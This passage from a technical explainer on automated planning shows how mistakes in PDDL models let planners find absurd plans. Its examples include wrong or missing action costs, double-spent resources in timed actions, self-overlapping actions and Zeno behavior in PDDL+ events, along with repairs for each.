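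**Mismatched units** are harder to notice than a free courier. A total of 0 for ten deliveries looks suspicious, but the planner's total of 200 in the fourth row of the table matches the couriers' actual bill of 200 euros. The error is in the driver's cost, and the plan never uses the driver. Weighted metrics carry a similar risk. Fox and Long give an example that minimizes the truck's fuel plus twice the car's. Such a weight works as an exchange rate, so the modeler has to get it right.

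**A reversed sign** can leave the problem without an optimal plan. Suppose the company can also fetch a delivered parcel back for 1 euro. If the courier's cost is entered as −20, sending a parcel out and fetching it back lowers the total cost by 19 euros, so adding another round trip always makes a plan cheaper.

A solvable classical planning problem, which has finitely many states, lacks an optimal plan exactly when a valid plan can include a cycle of actions whose total cost is negative. Without such a cycle, removing all cycles from a plan never raises its cost, and only finitely many cycle-free plans remain to compare. The IPC-2008 rules prevent the problem by excluding negative costs and requiring "minimize", but full PDDL2.1 does not prevent it. Fox and Long describe a metric that rewards fuel left in the tank, in a model where neither refueling nor tank size is limited. A planner can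 then improve the plan indefinitely by adding unnecessary refueling. They add that no program can decide in every case whether a problem with such numeric quantities has an optimal plan.

**A penalty that is too low** makes a planner give up something the author wanted. A soft goal is a goal that a plan may leave unmet at a price, and in the International Planning Competition's *Preferences Optimization* track of 2014, that price was an addition to the plan's cost. Keyder and Geffner showed how to express soft goals with ordinary actions. After an "end" action, much like the one in Klassen and colleagues' work on side effects, the planner must deal with every soft goal p in one of two ways:

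- collect(p) costs nothing but requires p to be true;
- forgo(p) requires p to be false and costs as much as the penalty.

An optimal planner forgoes a soft goal p whenever achieving it would add more to the plan's cost than the penalty for forgoing it. If delivering each of ten parcels costs 4 and forgoing each delivery costs 3, the planner delivers none, for a total cost of 30. A higher penalty solves this for an optimal planner. A satisficing planner may still forgo every soft goal, because doing so is a valid plan that is easy to find. Keyder and Geffner attribute an earlier cost-based planner's poor results partly to estimates that led it to forgo all its soft goals.

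### A limit on the harm from small errors

Most wrong costs are only slightly wrong, and then the loss is limited. Suppose every written cost c(a) is within e of the true cost c*(a). Let p be the plan the planner chooses, q the plan that is truly cheapest, and |p| and |q| their numbers of actions. Then

c*(p) ≤ c(p) + e·|p| ≤ c(q) + e·|p| ≤ c*(q) + e·|q| + e·|p|

The outer steps hold because each action's cost is off by at most e. The middle step holds because p is optimal in the written model, so c(p) ≤ c(q). The true cost of the chosen plan therefore exceeds the true optimum by at most e·(|p| + |q|).

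A plan can reach this limit. Suppose the first driver costs 4 per parcel and the second costs 6, but the modeler writes 5 for both, so each cost is wrong by 1. The planner may give all ten parcels to the second driver, at a true cost of 60 instead of 40. The excess of 20 equals 1 · (10 + 10).

Matsypura, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce*, prove a version for road networks in which each road has its own error limit. The chosen route's true cost exceeds the best route's by at most the sum of the limits along the two routes, and errors on other roads do not raise this bound. They also use such limits to decide when to stop measuring. If the highest plausible cost of the current route is below the lowest plausible cost of every alternative, more measurements cannot change the choice.

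Percentage errors give a limit that does not depend on length. If every written cost is within a fraction r of the true one, then

(1 − r)·c*(p) ≤ c(p) ≤ c(q) ≤ (1 + r)·c*(q)

If every action cost in the model is within 10 percent of its true value, the cheapest plan under the model costs at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the true optimum. Forgetting an action's `increase` effect sets its modeled cost to zero, an error of 100 percent, and the true cost of the chosen plan then has no such limit. A single missing line can therefore raise the plan's true cost more than small errors in every action cost.

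No similar limit exists for a missing precondition. If an impossible action is treated as having infinite cost, a modeled cost of 1 is wrong by an infinite amount, and the formula puts no limit on the loss. The effect of a wrong cost also shrinks as the error shrinks, whereas a precondition is either in the model or not. The plan in which the arm takes a block from under a tower costs 1 in the model, but the arm can't carry it out, however much cost is allowed.

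### The optimizer's curse

Errors in costs do not affect all plans equally, because the planner selects for them. Since p has the lowest written cost and q the lowest true cost, c(p) ≤ c(q) and c*(p) ≥ c*(q). Subtracting gives

c(p) − c*(p) ≤ c(q) − c*(q)

The model underestimates the cost of the chosen plan by at least as much as it underestimates the cost of the best plan. If the model has the correct cost for the best plan, it never overestimates the cost of the chosen one. This holds for any errors in the action costs.

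In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler studied the case of random errors and named the result the optimizer's curse. If each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the right side of the inequality averages zero. The left side then averages zero or less, so the chosen option tends to cost more than its estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof for values to maximize, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) states the result for costs to minimize.

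The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how similar they are. For options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler found an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than they first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects the figure for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. Errors that all options share reduce the effect. A planner may compare millions of plans, but many of them use the same actions and so contain the same errors.

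If all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the lowest one may still be the best guess, even if it turns out to cost more than estimated. The planner is more likely to choose wrongly when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose a company knows that its usual route costs exactly 100. Ten untried routes each cost 110, but the modeler's estimates of those costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 95. In about 82 percent of cases it is below 100, and the planner chooses an untried route over the cheaper usual one.

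Whether this applies to hand-set costs depends on how the modeler chose them. Two hundred driving times, guessed separately and about as often too high as too low, fit the assumptions well. Prices copied from a tariff contain no random errors, and if the modeler always pads costs, even the chosen plan's cost may be overestimated. A forgotten increase isn't random either. The planner picks the courier because of the selection effect in the inequality, which does not depend on averages over many guesses.

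A formula can mislead an optimizer even without random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model of the wrong form, fitted to unlimited data, recommends a treatment that achieves nothing. If the best treatment is at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model predicts that the treatment it recommends will achieve 95 percent of the best possible result. Morales and colleagues mention a navigation tool that assumes driving time depends on distance. Such a tool would tend to pick short roads with long queues, where the assumption is most wrong.

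Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with the value expected beforehand, which moves the least reliable estimates furthest toward that value. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the necessary probabilities. A modeler who has none can still check the costs of the actions in the chosen plan, since the selection effect makes those the most likely to be too low.

### Correcting costs with observed plans

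Morales and colleagues estimate action costs from plans people have been observed to follow. Their program searches for costs that make as many of these plans as possible optimal, and if approximate costs already exist, it changes them as little as it can.

Sometimes no action costs make all the plans optimal. Suppose one person travels from A to B through C, and another travels from A to C through B. If both plans are optimal, then the costs satisfy AC + CB ≤ AB and AB + BC ≤ AC. Adding these gives CB + BC ≤ 0, which is impossible when every action costs at least 1.

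Even when some set of costs fits the plans, the plans show only which option cost less, not how much less. Suppose the courier's cost is mistakenly set to 1, the lowest value they allow, and the company's records show the driver delivering every parcel. Raising the courier's cost to 4 or lowering the driver's to 1 would make those plans optimal, but neither change recovers the courier's true cost of 20. If the courier's cost is set to 4 and a later parcel requires a ferry that raises the driver's cost to 14, the planner will wrongly call the courier again.

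### Free actions and slow searches

A missing cost can also prevent the planner from finishing. A\*, the standard algorithm for optimal search, continues from the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Zero-cost actions don't increase the cost so far, so huge numbers of states can tie. Asai and Fukunaga, in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search* (2017), found that the rule for breaking ties matters a great deal in such models. Fukunaga, in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (2026), compared nine standard rules and proved that for any two of them, each can beat the other by any margin, depending on the problem.

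Actions with very low costs cause similar trouble. *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* (Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati, 2011) uses the example of a ten-bit counter that starts at 0 and wraps around. It can reach 1,022 by counting up 1,022 times or by counting down twice. Each step costs 1, except that wrapping around costs 512. Counting down costs 513 in total and counting up costs 1,022, but a search in order of cost counts up to about 500 before it follows the first step down. A search in order of length finds the two-step plan almost at once.

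Their travel problems have the same structure. Boarding a plane costs 1 and a flight costs 7,000 or 10,000, so a search guided by cost may try thousands of ways to move passengers on and off parked planes before it tries another flight. They tested this with LAMA, the leading cost-sensitive satisficing planner of the 2008 competition. With more than about eight passengers, LAMA found a first plan but completed none of its later searches for a better one. Guiding the search by the number of actions instead raised LAMA's quality score from 70.8 to 83.0 percent on these problems and from 79.2 to 93.6 percent on an elevator domain. In a woodworking domain, where costs vary less, the score fell from 76.6 to 64.1 percent.

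As a partial remedy, LAMA already added the estimated number of remaining actions to their estimated cost (Richter and Westphal, 2010, *The LAMA Planner*). This guides the search toward shorter plans, since five zero-cost actions count as 5 and two actions that cost 1 each count as 4. But the planner still ranks finished plans by the written costs, even where those costs are wrong.

Aghighi and Bäckström give a theoretical reason for the difficulty in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* (2015). If every action costs at least 1, a plan within a budget of k has at most k actions, and they show that finding one is then no harder than finding a plan of at most k steps. If actions can be free or have fractional costs, a small budget no longer limits the plan's length, and their results strongly indicate that the problem is substantially harder. Free actions are sometimes correct. In the competition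 domain Openstacks, every action except opening a new stack costs 0 by design, so a program that checks models can list the free actions but cannot determine which are mistakes.

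## Loopholes in models with numbers and durations

Under the 2008 competition rules, a wrong number could change only how the valid plans ranked. Full PDDL2.1 also lets preconditions and goals test numbers, and its actions can take time and overlap. These features create new ways for a plan that cannot work to satisfy every rule in the model.

### How a timed plan becomes a series of instants

A numeric variable such as (fuel) holds a real number. Conditions compare it with another expression, and effects assign, increase, decrease or scale it. A durative action is an action that takes time. In this example, a burner heats one room for five hours, using 10 liters from a tank that supplies the whole building:

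```
(:durative-action heat
  :parameters (?r - room)
  :duration (= ?duration 5)
  :condition (at start (>= (fuel) 10))
  :effect (and (at end (decrease (fuel) 10))
               (at end (warm ?r))))
```

Each condition applies "at start", "over all" or "at end", and each effect occurs "at start" or "at end". Fox and Long define what a timed plan means by translating it into instantaneous actions. An action that starts at time t and lasts d becomes:

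- an action at t that tests the start conditions and applies the start effects;
- an action at t + d that tests the end conditions and applies the end effects;
- checks of the "over all" conditions in between, one halfway between each two successive moments at which something in the plan happens.

Snap actions are the instantaneous actions at the start and end of a durative action, and a happening consists of all the actions at one moment. Conditions are tested in the state just before the happening, and effects hold from that moment on. The timed plan is valid if the resulting series of instantaneous actions is valid.

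Fox and Long add a rule, which they call "no moving targets", that two snap actions may not occur at the same moment if they interfere. Two snap actions interfere if one changes something that the other tests or uses, or if one adds a fact that the other deletes. Two decreases of the same number may occur at the same moment, because their order doesn't matter.

### Spending the same fuel twice

Suppose the tank holds 10 liters and the goal is to have two warm rooms. In the intended model the problem has no solution, but the action above allows this plan:

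| Time | Happening | Fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start heating room 1 (test: 10 ≥ 10) | 10 |
| 2 | Start heating room 2 (test: 10 ≥ 10) | 10 |
| 6 | Finish heating room 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Finish heating room 2 | −10 |

The model is wrong because it relies on the test at the start to reserve the fuel, but the test leaves that fuel available to the next action. An untimed version of "heat" would be correct because it would test and subtract the fuel in a single step.

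The remedy is to subtract the fuel when a burner starts, which leaves the tank empty for the second burner. The planner cannot avoid this by starting both burners at the same moment, because each start changes the fuel level that the other tests. A second test at the end would also block the plan in the table, but it would allow a plan in which another burner takes the fuel first and a delivery refills the tank just before the end.

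Fox and Long's general rule, to consume resources at the start of an action and produce them at the end, can be too strict. David Smith (2003), in *The Case for Durative Actions*, gives the example of a spacecraft that fires its thrusters to begin a turn, coasts for several minutes and fires them again to stop. PDDL2.1 has no effects between the two endpoints, so Smith's model uses all the propellant at the start and occupies the controller throughout. A planner therefore cannot use the controller while the spacecraft coasts, even though the controller is free then. In *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2006), Fox and Long agreed that limiting effects to the endpoints is restrictive.

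A plan can also use one machine for several tasks at once. In Fox and Long's example action for loading a truck, the crane must be empty at the start, but no effect makes it stop being empty. Read literally, the action lets one crane load ten crates at the same time, in 5 time units instead of about 50. The same omission would be harmless in an untimed model, since the crane is empty before and after each load. The timed action also needs an effect that deletes "empty" at the start and another that restores it at the end.

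Even then, another action could add "empty" halfway through. Smith makes this point about the spacecraft's controller, which an unrelated action could mark as free during a turn. An "over all" condition that the controller is in use prevents this, because any plan that frees the controller early becomes invalid.

Whether a double-spending plan appears can depend on the planner. Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Temporal Planning Domains*, call a domain inherently sequential if every plan in it can be rearranged so that its actions run one after another. After repairing several modeling errors, they found that all the temporal competition domains from 2002 to 2006 were inherently sequential. SGPlan, the winner in 2004 and 2006, relied on this property by planning sequentially and then rescheduling the actions to save time. Such a planner should report no solution for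 the two rooms, since the second burner has no fuel once the first has finished. The loophole would appear only when someone switched to a planner that fully handles overlapping actions.

A modeler can use the same property to test a plan by running its actions one at a time and checking whether the plan still works. Some correct plans also fail this test, such as one that mends a fuse by the light of a burning match.

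### Conditions that lapse at the endpoints

An "over all" condition applies to the open interval between the start and the end, and to neither endpoint. Suppose a truck needs four minutes to cross a drawbridge:

```
(:durative-action cross
  :parameters (?t - truck)
  :duration (= ?duration 4)
  :condition (and (at start (near-side ?t))
                  (over all (bridge-down)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (near-side ?t)))
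               (at end (far-side ?t))))
```

The action that lowers the bridge adds "bridge-down" when it ends, and the action that raises it deletes "bridge-down" when it starts. This plan is valid:

| Time | Happenings |
|---|---|
| 5 | The bridge finishes lowering, and the truck starts to cross |
| 9 | The truck finishes crossing, and the bridge starts to rise |

If the truck is one second late, it is still on the bridge when the bridge moves. The modeler has misread the rule for "over all" conditions, which don't have to hold at an action's endpoints. Fox and Long left out the endpoints deliberately, so that a truck can drive off at the moment loading ends. This also lets an action's start effect establish its own "over all" condition, as when heating a pan makes "heating" true. A modeler who wants a condition to hold at the endpoints as well has to write it three times, as "at start",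 "over all" and "at end". The end of the crossing would then test "bridge-down", which would interfere with raising the bridge, so the planner would have to leave a gap between the two.

The same rule makes an obvious safeguard for fuel ineffective. Suppose the modeler replaces the start test in the original "heat" action with (over all (>= (fuel) 0)), and the tank holds 4 liters. The level stays at 4 throughout the open interval and drops to −6 at the endpoint, where the condition no longer applies. Writing the condition as "at end" doesn't help, because end conditions are evaluated before the subtraction. If the action subtracts the fuel at the start instead, the level is already −6 when the "over all" condition is first checked, and the plan is invalid.

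### Effects at the wrong end

A planner may use a start effect as soon as the action has begun. This is often correct. In one of Fox and Long's examples, an agent in a dark basement strikes a match and picks up a coin while the match burns. But suppose building a bridge takes 30 days and the modeler labels its only effect "at start":

| Day | Flawed plan | Intended plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start building | Start building |
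| 2 | Drive across | |
| 31 | Finish building | Finish building |
| 32 | | Drive across |

This is a modeling error, and moving the effect to the end of the action corrects it. Delete effects, by contrast, usually belong at the start. If a rover's old location is deleted only when its drive ends, the rover still counts as parked there for the whole drive. It can then recharge at a sunny spot while driving away from it.

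If a plan could stop before an action ends, a planner could start the action for a useful effect at the start and avoid an unwanted effect at the end. Fox and Long closed this loophole in the language by requiring every valid plan to include the end of each action it starts. They mention that the planner Sapa could stop its search while effects were still pending.

PDDL2.1 also lets the planner choose the length of some actions, which assumes that someone can end them at the chosen time. Drew McDermott (2003), in *PDDL2.1 — The Art of the Possible?*, objected that an agent locked out of the kitchen cannot stop water from boiling. Fox and Long's heating action requires the agent to be by the pan at both the start and the end. Without the end condition, a plan could have the agent leave through a door that locks behind it, and the heating would still stop on time in the model. The end condition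 rules out this plan, although the model still doesn't describe the pan boiling dry.

### An action that overlaps itself

A washing machine takes 60 minutes per load, and the goal is five clean loads. This action is correct:

```
(:durative-action wash
  :parameters (?m - machine)
  :duration (= ?duration 60)
  :condition (at start (free ?m))
  :effect (and (at start (not (free ?m)))
               (at end (free ?m))
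               (at end (increase (loads) 1))))
```

If the modeler leaves out everything that mentions "free", a planner could start the same machine at minutes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and have five clean loads at minute 65, instead of after about 300 minutes. Numbers make such plans attractive because each copy of the action adds another load. With ordinary facts, a second copy usually only repeats what the first one achieved.

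Rintanen (2007), in *Complexity of Concurrent Temporal Planning*, pointed out that the definition of PDDL2.1 leaves it unclear whether a ground action may overlap itself, so the fault is partly in the language. Some later definitions settle the question. Micheli, Scala and Valentini (2026), in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+*, count a plan as valid only if no action overlaps itself. Their translation into discrete PDDL+ enforces this with a flag for each action that stays true while the action runs.

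Modelers should not rely on the ban on self-overlap alone. If "wash" had a second parameter for the load, washing load 1 and washing load 2 would be different ground actions, so the ban would not stop one machine from washing both at once. The "free" condition prevents this under either reading of the language.

### Quantities without limits

The drive action in the first section represented fuel levels as facts. An empty tank had no next lower level, so the truck could not drive. If the modeler replaces the levels with a number and writes only (decrease (fuel ?v) 1), the fuel level can fall below zero. PDDL2.1 has no way to declare a variable's range, so the modeler has to build each limit into the actions.

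Upper limits are easier to miss. Fox and Long's recharge action for a rover requires the energy level to be no higher than the battery's capacity at the start, and adds the new charge at the end. Suppose the capacity is 100 and a recharge adds 50:

| Time | Happening | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start recharging (test: 100 ≤ 100) | 100 |
| 11 | Finish recharging | 150 |
| 12 | Start a drive that needs 120 | 30 |

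No battery of that size could power the drive. Fox and Long warn that their example ignores capacity and suggest tracking free space as a second resource. Recharging uses space at the start and produces energy at the end, while driving uses energy at the start and produces space at the end. If the battery gains 5 units an hour, the action becomes:

```
(:durative-action recharge
  :parameters (?x - rover)
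  :duration (<= ?duration (/ (space ?x) 5))
  :condition (at start (in-sun ?x))
  :effect (and
    (at start (decrease (space ?x) (* 5 ?duration)))
    (at end (increase (energy ?x) (* 5 ?duration)))))
```

A rover with 80 units of energy and 20 units of space left in its battery can now recharge for at most four hours. Overlapping recharges cannot overfill the battery, because the first one has already reduced the available space.

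This encoding also rejects some good plans. Smith notes that a Mars rover may charge from its solar panels while it drives. Suppose the battery starts at 20 units, driving uses 6 units an hour, the panels supply 5, and the drive takes ten hours. The real level falls from 20 to 10, but the model requires all 60 units at the start. PDDL2.1 can describe the real behavior with continuous effects, such as (decrease (energy ?x) (* #t 6)), where #t is the time since the action began. An "over all" condition then applies to the level as it changes. Bajada, Fox and Long (2021) explain in *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* that planners that assume linear change need to test such a condition only immediately before and after each happening.

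A program can sometimes infer a variable's range from the actions. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) describes a program that does this for a system that needs finite ranges to prove timed problems unsolvable. The ranges could also help a modeler find errors. For example, a range for fuel that extends to −10 would be a reason to check the model, but it wouldn't prove an error because the program overestimates ranges.

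### Gaps that no machine can execute

PDDL2.1 requires interfering happenings to be separated in time, but its formal definition allows any gap greater than zero. Suppose a match burns for five seconds. Picking up a coin is instantaneous and requires light and a free hand, and putting the coin in a pocket frees the hand again. Each step interferes with the next, so they cannot happen at the same time. But a plan that collects 1,000 coins by the light of one match is still valid, with about 2.5 milliseconds between steps.

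The usual remedy is epsilon separation, a minimum gap ε between interfering happenings. If ε is 0.1 seconds, the first coin must be picked up at least 0.1 seconds after the match is lit and the last at least 0.1 seconds before it goes out, with at least 0.2 seconds between successive coins. This allows 25 coins, which is still optimistic because ε describes how precisely a machine can time its actions, not how long a hand takes to pick up a coin. Giving the pick-up action a realistic duration corrects the model.

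Without a minimum gap, a problem may also have no fastest plan. With the correct "wash" action, five loads in one machine take 300 minutes plus four gaps, and a planner can always make the gaps smaller. With a minimum gap ε of 0.001 minutes, the fastest plan takes 300.004 minutes.

The value of ε isn't part of a PDDL model. Fox and Long introduced it for checking plans, set it in the validator and told planner developers about it informally. They suggested that letting each domain's author choose it might be better. Until domains specify ε, the same plan could pass with one setting and fail with another. If ε is larger than the machine needs, it also rules out workable plans.

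Validators need a tolerance for numbers as well. If an action has to occur at exactly √2, no finite decimal is correct, but a validator with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts 1.41. Fox and Long used the same value for this tolerance and for the minimum gap.

Happenings that do not interfere need no gap between them, as with the truck and the drawbridge. Fox and Long acknowledge that exact simultaneity is impossible in the real world. They discuss a stricter standard from research on automata, which would accept a plan only if all plans with slightly different timing also worked, but they report that checking this is intractable.

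### How self-overlap and separation affect planning

Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2020), in *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time*, which they extended in a 2022 journal article, studied how hard it is to decide whether a timed problem has a plan. Their problems contain facts and durations but no numeric variables. The answer depends on the two rules that PDDL2.1 left open:

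| | Minimum gap ε | Any gap above zero |
|---|---|---|
| No self-overlap | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Self-overlap allowed | EXPSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

A PSPACE-complete result means timed planning is no harder than classical planning, at least in this theoretical sense. EXPSPACE-complete problems can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No program can give the right answer in every case of an undecidable problem.

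The proof of undecidability uses a puzzle in which tiles with matching edges must fill a corridor of unknown width. Each tile is an action that lasts one time unit. The planner starts one action for each column of the first row, and because the gaps between starts can be arbitrarily small, any number of starts fits into the first time unit. The actions then end in the order they began. Each end shows which tile is directly above the next position, so the planner can check that the new tile matches it. The running actions thus serve as a memory of unlimited size, and the puzzle can represent any computation. Every plan contains finitely many actions, so the proof does not depend on Zeno behavior.

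A minimum gap, ε, limits that memory. Gigante and colleagues treat the start of an action as interfering with itself, so at most the action's longest duration divided by ε copies can run at once. This limit can be too high to prevent absurd plans. With a 60-minute wash and an ε of 0.001 minutes, one machine could wash 60,000 loads at once.

Banning self-overlap removes both the undecidability and the 60,000 loads, and it seems to have few drawbacks. Rintanen looked through the temporal problems in research papers and planning competitions and found none that required an action to overlap itself.

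## Zeno behavior, or unlimited events in limited time

The Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued that a runner can never finish a race, because the runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. At a steady speed, these stages take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the total time, and the series has a finite sum:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

Infinitely many stages therefore fit into one time unit. This is harmless for the runner, whose stages only describe one continuous run. In a planning model, however, each stage can be a separate action or event with its own effect, such as adding energy to a battery.

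Zeno behavior occurs when infinitely many actions or events happen in a finite time. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026) note in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* that real physical systems never behave this way, so it always comes from a simplification in the model.

Zeno behavior takes two forms in planning. The planner can choose arbitrarily many steps, though always a finite number, because a plan is a finite list. Events that the model triggers automatically can be infinite in number, which may leave the plan's outcome undefined.

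### Charging in ever shorter sessions

Suppose a charger supplies 10 units of energy an hour, in sessions of up to one hour:

```
(:durative-action charge
  :parameters (?r - rover)
  :duration (<= ?duration 1)
  :condition (at start (idle ?r))
  :effect (and (at start (not (idle ?r)))
               (at end (idle ?r))
               (at end (increase (energy ?r) 10))))
```

The modeler intended the 10 units as the gain from a full session, but the duration line sets only a maximum, so the rover gains 10 units from any session, however short. N sessions of just under 1/N hours each yield 10N units, so the model allows a plan that collects a million units in under an hour.

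The problem also has no fastest plan. Collecting 100 units takes ten sessions, and halving every session and every gap between them gives a valid plan that takes half as long. Repeating this brings the total time arbitrarily close to zero, whereas smaller gaps in the previous section's washing machine example saved only a tiny fraction of the 300 minutes.

If interfering happenings must be at least ε apart, a fastest plan exists again. Starting and ending a session both change "idle", so each session must last at least ε, and the next one must start at least ε after it ends. N sessions then take at least (2N − 1)ε hours. If ε is 0.001 hours, 500 sessions fit into an hour and yield 5,000 units. The fastest plan for 100 units takes 0.019 hours, or about 68 seconds, although the real charger needs ten hours.

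Some planners require no gap. *Numerical Integration and Dynamic Discretization in Heuristic Search Planning over Hybrid Domains* (2017) describes one that accepts any finite number of instantaneous actions at a single moment, even if they interfere with each other. If "charge" were instantaneous, such a planner could collect the million units without any time passing.

The repair is to make the gain proportional to the duration:

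```
(at end (increase (energy ?r) (* 10 ?duration)))
```

N sessions of 1/N hours each now yield N · 10/N = 10 units. Fixing the duration at one hour would also close the loophole, but it would rule out short sessions that the real charger allows.

Making the gain shrink with the duration is not enough to prevent Zeno behavior. Batteries charge more slowly as they fill, so a modeler might write the gain from a session of d hours as 10d − 4d². A full hour then yields 6 units, but two half-hour sessions yield 8, and N equal sessions yield 10 − 4/N. The total now stays below 10, but splitting the hour further always increases it. This happens because the formula calculates each session's gain as if the battery started empty. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* avoids this error in its model of a planetary lander, where the charging rate depends on the battery's current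 level.

### Events that trigger themselves

The lander model is written in PDDL+, the extension of PDDL that Fox and Long presented in that 2006 paper. PDDL+ adds processes, which change numbers continuously while a condition holds, and events, which happen as soon as their preconditions are true. A plan lists only the actions, so a validator has to work out which events they trigger.

Vašíček and colleagues discuss a bank that charges a service fee of 10 when a balance falls below 1,000. In PDDL+, a first attempt might look like this:

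```
(:event service-fee
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (< (balance) 1000)
  :effect (decrease (balance) 10))
```

A customer with 10,000 withdraws 8,000 and later 1,500, which leaves 500. Because this is below 1,000, an event deducts a fee of 10. The new balance of 490 is still below 1,000, so the event keeps repeating. PDDL+ does not let time pass or actions occur while an event's preconditions hold, so all the repetitions happen at the same moment. The account never reaches a final balance, and no later action can take place.

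The intended result is 490. The modeler can get it by adding a fact, "no fee yet", which the event requires and deletes. Vašíček and colleagues found that this was not enough in the event calculus, the logic they use. In that logic, a new balance holds only after the moment of the withdrawal, and no moment is the first one after it, so their program searched forever for the time of the fee. They fixed the model by charging the fee either a millionth of a time unit after the withdrawal or together with it. PDDL+ doesn't have this second problem because its effects hold from the moment of the change.

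Two events can also keep triggering each other. In another example, one event turns a light off whenever it is on, and a second turns it on whenever it is off. The model doesn't specify how fast the light should blink, so it blinks infinitely fast, and whether it is on is undefined.

Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, stop such loops with an extra rule. An event happens only when its preconditions become true, and it cannot happen again unless they have been false at some time in between. Each event therefore happens at most once at any moment. Under this rule the bank charges one fee, even without the extra fact. If an action turns on the blinking light, the light goes off, comes on again and stays on. The rule determines this outcome regardless of how the modeler meant the light to behave. They also advise that an event should normally delete one of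 its own preconditions, which both blinking events already do.

### A bouncing ball and two water tanks

Events can also be infinite in number when time passes between them. Suppose someone drops a ball from 5 meters, gravity is 10 meters per second squared, and each impact reverses the ball's velocity and halves its speed. The ball first lands after 1 second, at 10 meters per second. It leaves the floor at 5 meters per second and lands again 1 second later. The following bounces last 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 seconds, so impact n occurs at

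3 − 4/2ⁿ seconds

and all infinitely many impacts occur before second 3.

The ball's height and speed both approach zero toward second 3, so the natural conclusion is that the ball lies still from then on. A validator that processes the events one at a time never reaches second 3. Howey and colleagues write that VAL does not handle such cases and will either fail unpredictably or never terminate. If each impact also switches a lamp on or off, the lamp has no defined state at second 3, because its state never settles beforehand.

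These events can make the model both too strict and too permissive. Under Fox and Long's definitions, only finitely many events may come between two actions. A plan to pick up the ball at second 4 is therefore invalid, because infinitely many bounces come first, even though the plan would be easy to carry out in reality. But if claiming a prize requires 1,000 bounces, a plan that claims it immediately after the 1,000th is valid, because that impact comes just before second 3, with finitely many events before it. This plan would fail in reality, since by the 17th bounce the modeled ball rises only about 0.3 nanometers, roughly the width of an atom.

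A second example from Vašíček and colleagues could mislead someone checking a model for safety. Two leaking tanks share one supply pipe, which switches to a tank as soon as that tank's level drops to 50. Each tank loses 20 units of water per time unit, and the pipe supplies 30. Both tanks hold 100 units at time 10, when the pipe starts filling the right one:

| Time | The pipe switches to | Left tank | Right tank |
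|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | Left | 50 | 125 |
| 16.25 | Right | 87.5 | 50 |
| 18.125 | Left | 50 | 68.75 |
| 19.0625 | Right | 59.375 | 50 |

Each interval between switches is half as long as the previous one, and infinitely many switches occur before time 20. Neither tank falls below 50 before then, so a program that examines finite runs of the model never finds a violation. But the tanks together lose 10 units more per time unit than the pipe supplies. At time 20 they hold 100 units in total, and after that at least one of them must be below 50. The program misses this shortage because the model allows the pipe to switch instantly.

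Requiring the pipe to stay at each tank for at least one time unit repairs the model and lets the levels drop as they would in reality. The same repair fails for the ball because, as Vašíček and colleagues point out, a minimum time between impacts makes it fall through the floor. They suggest ending the bouncing once a bounce is short enough, or subtracting a fixed amount of speed at every impact.

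### The condition on PDDL+ events

Fox and Long require every event to have at least one numeric precondition, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) restates. This requirement ties events to quantities that processes can change, such as the height of a ball. Howey and colleagues find these events more interesting because an event that only discrete changes can trigger always coincides with the start or end of an action, so the modeler could perhaps write it as an effect of that action.

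Requiring events to have a numeric precondition does not prevent Zeno behavior. The service fee and the ball's impact already have one. The blinking light has none, but adding a comparison that is always true, such as 1 ≥ 0, would satisfy the requirement without changing the model's behavior.

Fox and Long also limit their paper to problems in which simultaneous events give the same result in any order. For practical use, they suggest banning event cascades, in which one event triggers another at the same moment. This ban would exclude the blinking light. The bouncing ball satisfies all three restrictions, since its only event happens once per impact.

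The reason for restricting cascades is a proof that they can carry out any computation. The proof uses a register machine, a simple computer that can add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another instruction if the register is zero. Each instruction becomes an event that changes a number and triggers the event for the next instruction. One action starts the program, and the goal is that the program halts. The one-action plan is therefore valid exactly when the program halts, which no validator can determine for every program. A validator can always check a PDDL2.1 plan because the plan lists every moment at which something changes.

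### What discrete time cures and what it hides

Many PDDL+ planners divide time into steps of a fixed length δ. Micheli and colleagues rely on this when they translate timed problems into PDDL+. In their translation, each action locks the facts and numbers it uses to keep interfering actions apart, and the locks must open once time has passed. A process raises a counter at a rate of 1, and whenever the counter is above 0, an event opens all the locks and resets the counter to 0.

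The same model is correct in discrete time but broken in continuous time. In discrete time, the counter equals δ at the start of each step. The event happens once, and the counter stays at 0 until the next step. In continuous time, the counter rises above 0 immediately after every reset, so the event would happen infinitely often in any interval. Micheli and colleagues say they chose discrete time to avoid this Zeno behavior, and add that a minimum gap would also prevent it.

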